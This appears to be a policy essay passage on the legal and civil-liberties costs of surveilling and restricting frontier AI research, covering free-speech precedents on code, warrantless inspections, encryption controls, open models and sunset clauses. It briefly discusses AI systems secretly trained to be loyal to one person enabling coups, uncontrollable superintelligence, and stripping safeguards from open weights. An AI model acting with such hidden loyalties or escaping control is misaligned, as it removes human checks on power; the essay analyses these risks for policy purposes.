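The best-known argument for much wider surveillance is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far, humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and ordinary policing could not stop them all.

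Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both, depending on the threat. He describes an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that a government could use it for totalitarian ends.

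The household-bomb example doesn't yet fit superintelligence, because developers need thousands of rare chips. But Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor a small group of researchers now to avoid having to monitor every home computer later. This is a good reason to accept some monitoring of researchers if research bans slow progress, which is uncertain.

Critics reply that surveillance can itself cause a permanent disaster. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought fear of other catastrophes could help bring it about. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object to letting a small group of experts define the danger and then use it to justify drastic measures. Caplan's number is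 only a guess, but a comparison of risks should still include the risks that preventive measures create.

Surveillance can also change how innocent people behave. Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013. AI researchers under surveillance might similarly avoid legal work on alignment because it resembles forbidden work.

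### Code and research as speech

American law makes it harder to censor research than to restrict chips. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and several courts have treated computer code as speech. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program. At the time, export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed a government licence to publish it online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did.

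Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write, discuss and teach algorithms, whereas weights are numbers that only a machine can use. Hardware has no such protection. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so courts could draw the line between algorithms and weights differently. Still, a cap on training computation would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than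 a ban on publishing papers.

Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

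A ban on publishing algorithms would struggle to survive a court challenge. The government could probably show that any damage would be irreparable, because nobody can unpublish a paper. But a paper on a method that makes training 5% cheaper does no immediate harm. The danger comes when hundreds of such papers accumulate and someone has enough chips to use them. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that AI can cause harm than anything available when Mark and Scher wrote, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular paper would cause harm.

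The government has won one important case of this kind. In 1979, a federal judge blocked a magazine called The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge thought free speech could not protect information that might end all life, and with it all speech. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the decision, so it only weakly supports a ban on AI research.

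The American government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Supporters of a research ban see this "born secret" rule as a model. But the government controlled most knowledge of bomb design from the start, while companies and universities have published many of the main methods of modern AI. Prosecutors also hesitate to bring such cases because a public trial can reveal more of the secret.

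Rules on releasing models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher treat a licensing system as an administrative restraint, which courts can accept if it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge, and if the government has to justify any refusal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent, which suggests that courts may give some weight to future harm. Mark and Scher expect judges to find AI-assisted biological weapons a more convincing reason for these rules than loss of control.

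Signing a treaty would not avoid these limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. A policy could ban certain experiments without banning people from describing the methods. Dangerous ideas could then circulate, but data centre inspectors could still stop anyone from using them in a large training run. The government could also hire key researchers and have them agree to submit their writing for review. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in 1980.

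### What happened to encryption controls

The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged show how hard software can be to control. Scher and colleagues cite the rules as a precedent because they held back private cryptography until 1996, and some limits lasted until 2000. But the rules failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters then printed the source code as books, which the rules let them export, and volunteers overseas scanned later versions back into computers.

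Meanwhile, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks governments could control AI more successfully than encryption, because AI depends on centralised infrastructure. That is true of training. Anyone with an ordinary computer could use PGP, but someone who copies a new training algorithm still needs a data centre's chips to run it. The algorithm would still spread as PGP did, so the history supports limits on computing power more than a ban on publishing.

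Some American states now protect access to computers by law. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires any state restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored and necessary for a compelling government interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and elsewhere have proposed similar measures. These laws would not block a national ban, because valid federal law overrides state law. They could still slow enforcement, because the federal government cannot order state police to carry out a federal programme.

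### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches extends to business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. But an inspector can get that kind of warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that the business was chosen under a reasonable general plan, such as one that covers every data centre above a certain size.

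Businesses in a few closely regulated industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. In 2015, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. The government could argue that frontier AI is as dangerous as mining, particularly if Congress had already put the industry under detailed licensing. A court might disagree because AI has no long history of regulation. A drafter can avoid this risk by providing for warrants from the start.

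Congress already requires warrants for some chemical weapons inspections. If an American owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. MIRI's draft gives governments 24 hours to open a suspected site. That is usually enough time to find a judge, but officials might not be able to show probable cause by then, for example if their evidence is an anonymous tip or secret intelligence that a government refuses to show the judge.

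Researchers' homes and phones have stronger protection from searches than data centres do, and a researcher could refuse to answer an inspector's questions if the answers might be incriminating. The law is less clear about monitoring software on work devices. A private employer may install it voluntarily, but the Fourth Amendment would apply if the government required it. The Supreme Court accepted compulsory drug tests for railway workers in 1989 because of the danger to the public, so courts might also uphold a well-designed monitoring rule for a few frontier companies.

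### Regulatory capture and open models

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025. The phrase means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's standard account of the idea, argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

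Parts of the prevention proposals could favour large, established AI companies. Under MIRI's draft, a company could keep selling a model it had trained before the treaty, but no newcomer could train a model to match it. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into larger data centres, many of which belong to the biggest technology companies. The Sanders-Casar bill would require a federal charter, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can get one more easily than a start-up.

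However, investors value the leading companies largely for the models they expect them to build next, which a ban would prevent. The fairest way to test Sacks's accusation is to ask which companies each rule would hurt. Amodei's waiting period for much stronger models would hurt the leading company most, while his chip controls and crackdown on distillation would mainly hurt its rivals. The accusation is therefore more plausible for the latter two rules.

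Critics also worry about how these policies would affect open models, whose weights anyone can download. People can study and modify such a model, and no company can cut off their access or read their conversations. In a 2023 statement organised by Mozilla, more than 1,800 people, including Yann LeCun, warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and reduce competition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, because one stolen or faulty model could affect everyone.

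Leicht expects security officials to restrict open models first. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Mapping AI Policy* that open models reduce the concentration of power but make it harder to stop malicious users and enforce rules. With many developers, one may catch another's mistakes, but competition can also push them to spend less on safety.

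A training cap doesn't require a general ban on open models, since it applies equally to models that companies keep private. The strongest case for restricting release concerns models that can automate AI research, because anyone with hidden chips could use them to develop forbidden methods. Governments would have to act before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. As Reason describes it, it forbids possession of any system with a precursor trait, so it might make criminals of people who had legally downloaded a capable model. Such a law should at least exempt copies that people obtained before it took effect.

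### Whether a race would concentrate more power

Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of their plan, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how that power could become permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that could do their work might remove that check, particularly if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person.

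This is a strong reply, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone could control the superintelligence, which MIRI itself doubts. If nobody can, the race risks extinction rather than dictatorship. The second is that one group would get far ahead of everyone else. Several companies are close to the frontier and strong open models are coming from China, so a race might leave power divided among many rivals. However, automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

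The reply also compares a race that goes badly with a ban that works as intended. In an invented example, a race has a 10% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship. A ban has a 2% chance of producing one through its enforcement powers, and otherwise a 30% chance of collapsing and restarting the race. The total risk with the ban is then about 5%, half the risk without it. If the enforcement powers carried an 8% risk instead, the total would be nearly 11%, slightly higher than without a ban. With these numbers, a ban reduces the risk of dictatorship only if the risk from its enforcement powers is below about 7%.

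Leicht thinks government control of AI could become permanent, much as a company's could. Officials could use the most advanced models to monitor everyone else's chips and stop rivals from catching up. He thinks this process has already begun informally. Under a recent executive order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as a national security matter, and the government gets access to new models before the public does. Sacks fought an earlier version of the order but won only a short delay and a quicker review.

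A ban would prevent this outcome only if it applied to the government too, as ControlAI's British draft does. MIRI's draft also covers state projects, but it allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues included this to make the treaty acceptable to governments. It is probably the draft's most dangerous concession, because a secret military project could give its owners the kind of power the treaty is meant to prevent. Even a perfect ban would leave governments free to use existing AI for surveillance and propaganda, which other laws would have to address.

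### Safeguards and what they cost

A law can limit inspectors to a list of research types and forbid officials to use what they find for anything else. The ban on other uses hardly weakens detection, since tax offences and political opinions have little to do with AI training. Limiting inspectors to the list weakens it more, because someone may invent a method that is not on it. Adding the new method could take up to 240 days under normal American procedure, based on the periods that Mark and Scher give for two White House reviews and a public comment period. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would roughly halve in that time. Congress could allow faster changes, but the public would then have less chance to object.

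Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Secret courts have a mixed record. The American court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but during three months of 2013 it required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received. A judge who would otherwise hear only the government's side should therefore also hear from a lawyer who argues against the search. Even a short delay gives a suspect time to delete files, so inspectors would need permission to seal the building while the judge decides.

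Sunset clauses make powers expire unless legislators renew them. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, and the government used one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014, an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, when the section was about to expire, and let the section lapse in 2020. The deadline helped, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed to legislators and the public how the government was using the section.

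A sunset clause in an AI treaty could encourage violators to wait for the deadline and make other countries doubt that inspections would continue. Drafters could reduce both problems by letting only the most intrusive powers expire, such as monitoring software and stings, while the training limit and chip inspections stayed in force. MIRI's draft already has a review every three years, which would be a convenient time to renew the expiring powers.

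Automated checks could protect privacy best. Scher describes software that reads a company's code and reports only apparent violations, such as a new training method, without showing inspectors the rest. False alarms would weaken this protection. If 20,000 researchers each submitted code 250 times a year and the software wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand, inspectors would read 5,000 innocent submissions a year. Making the software less sensitive would reduce that number but let more violations through. A skilled violator might also disguise forbidden work well enough to fool the software but not a human expert.

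Automation also removes a practical limit on surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. With software, a much smaller staff could do the same, and they could switch a program from detecting AI research to detecting political dissent by giving it a new instruction. Outside auditors could check the program and record every change to it, but they would have to keep the details secret because violators could use that information to practise avoiding detection.

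Leicht wants civilian agencies and independent evaluators to do as much of this work as possible, since Congress and the public can see more of what they do. He also wants Congress to legislate soon, because laws passed in a panic, like the PATRIOT Act, tend to give the executive more power. Civilian inspectors would know less than intelligence agencies about secret foreign projects. The agencies could pass them tips, but if nobody can check those tips, inspectors would sometimes search the wrong building.
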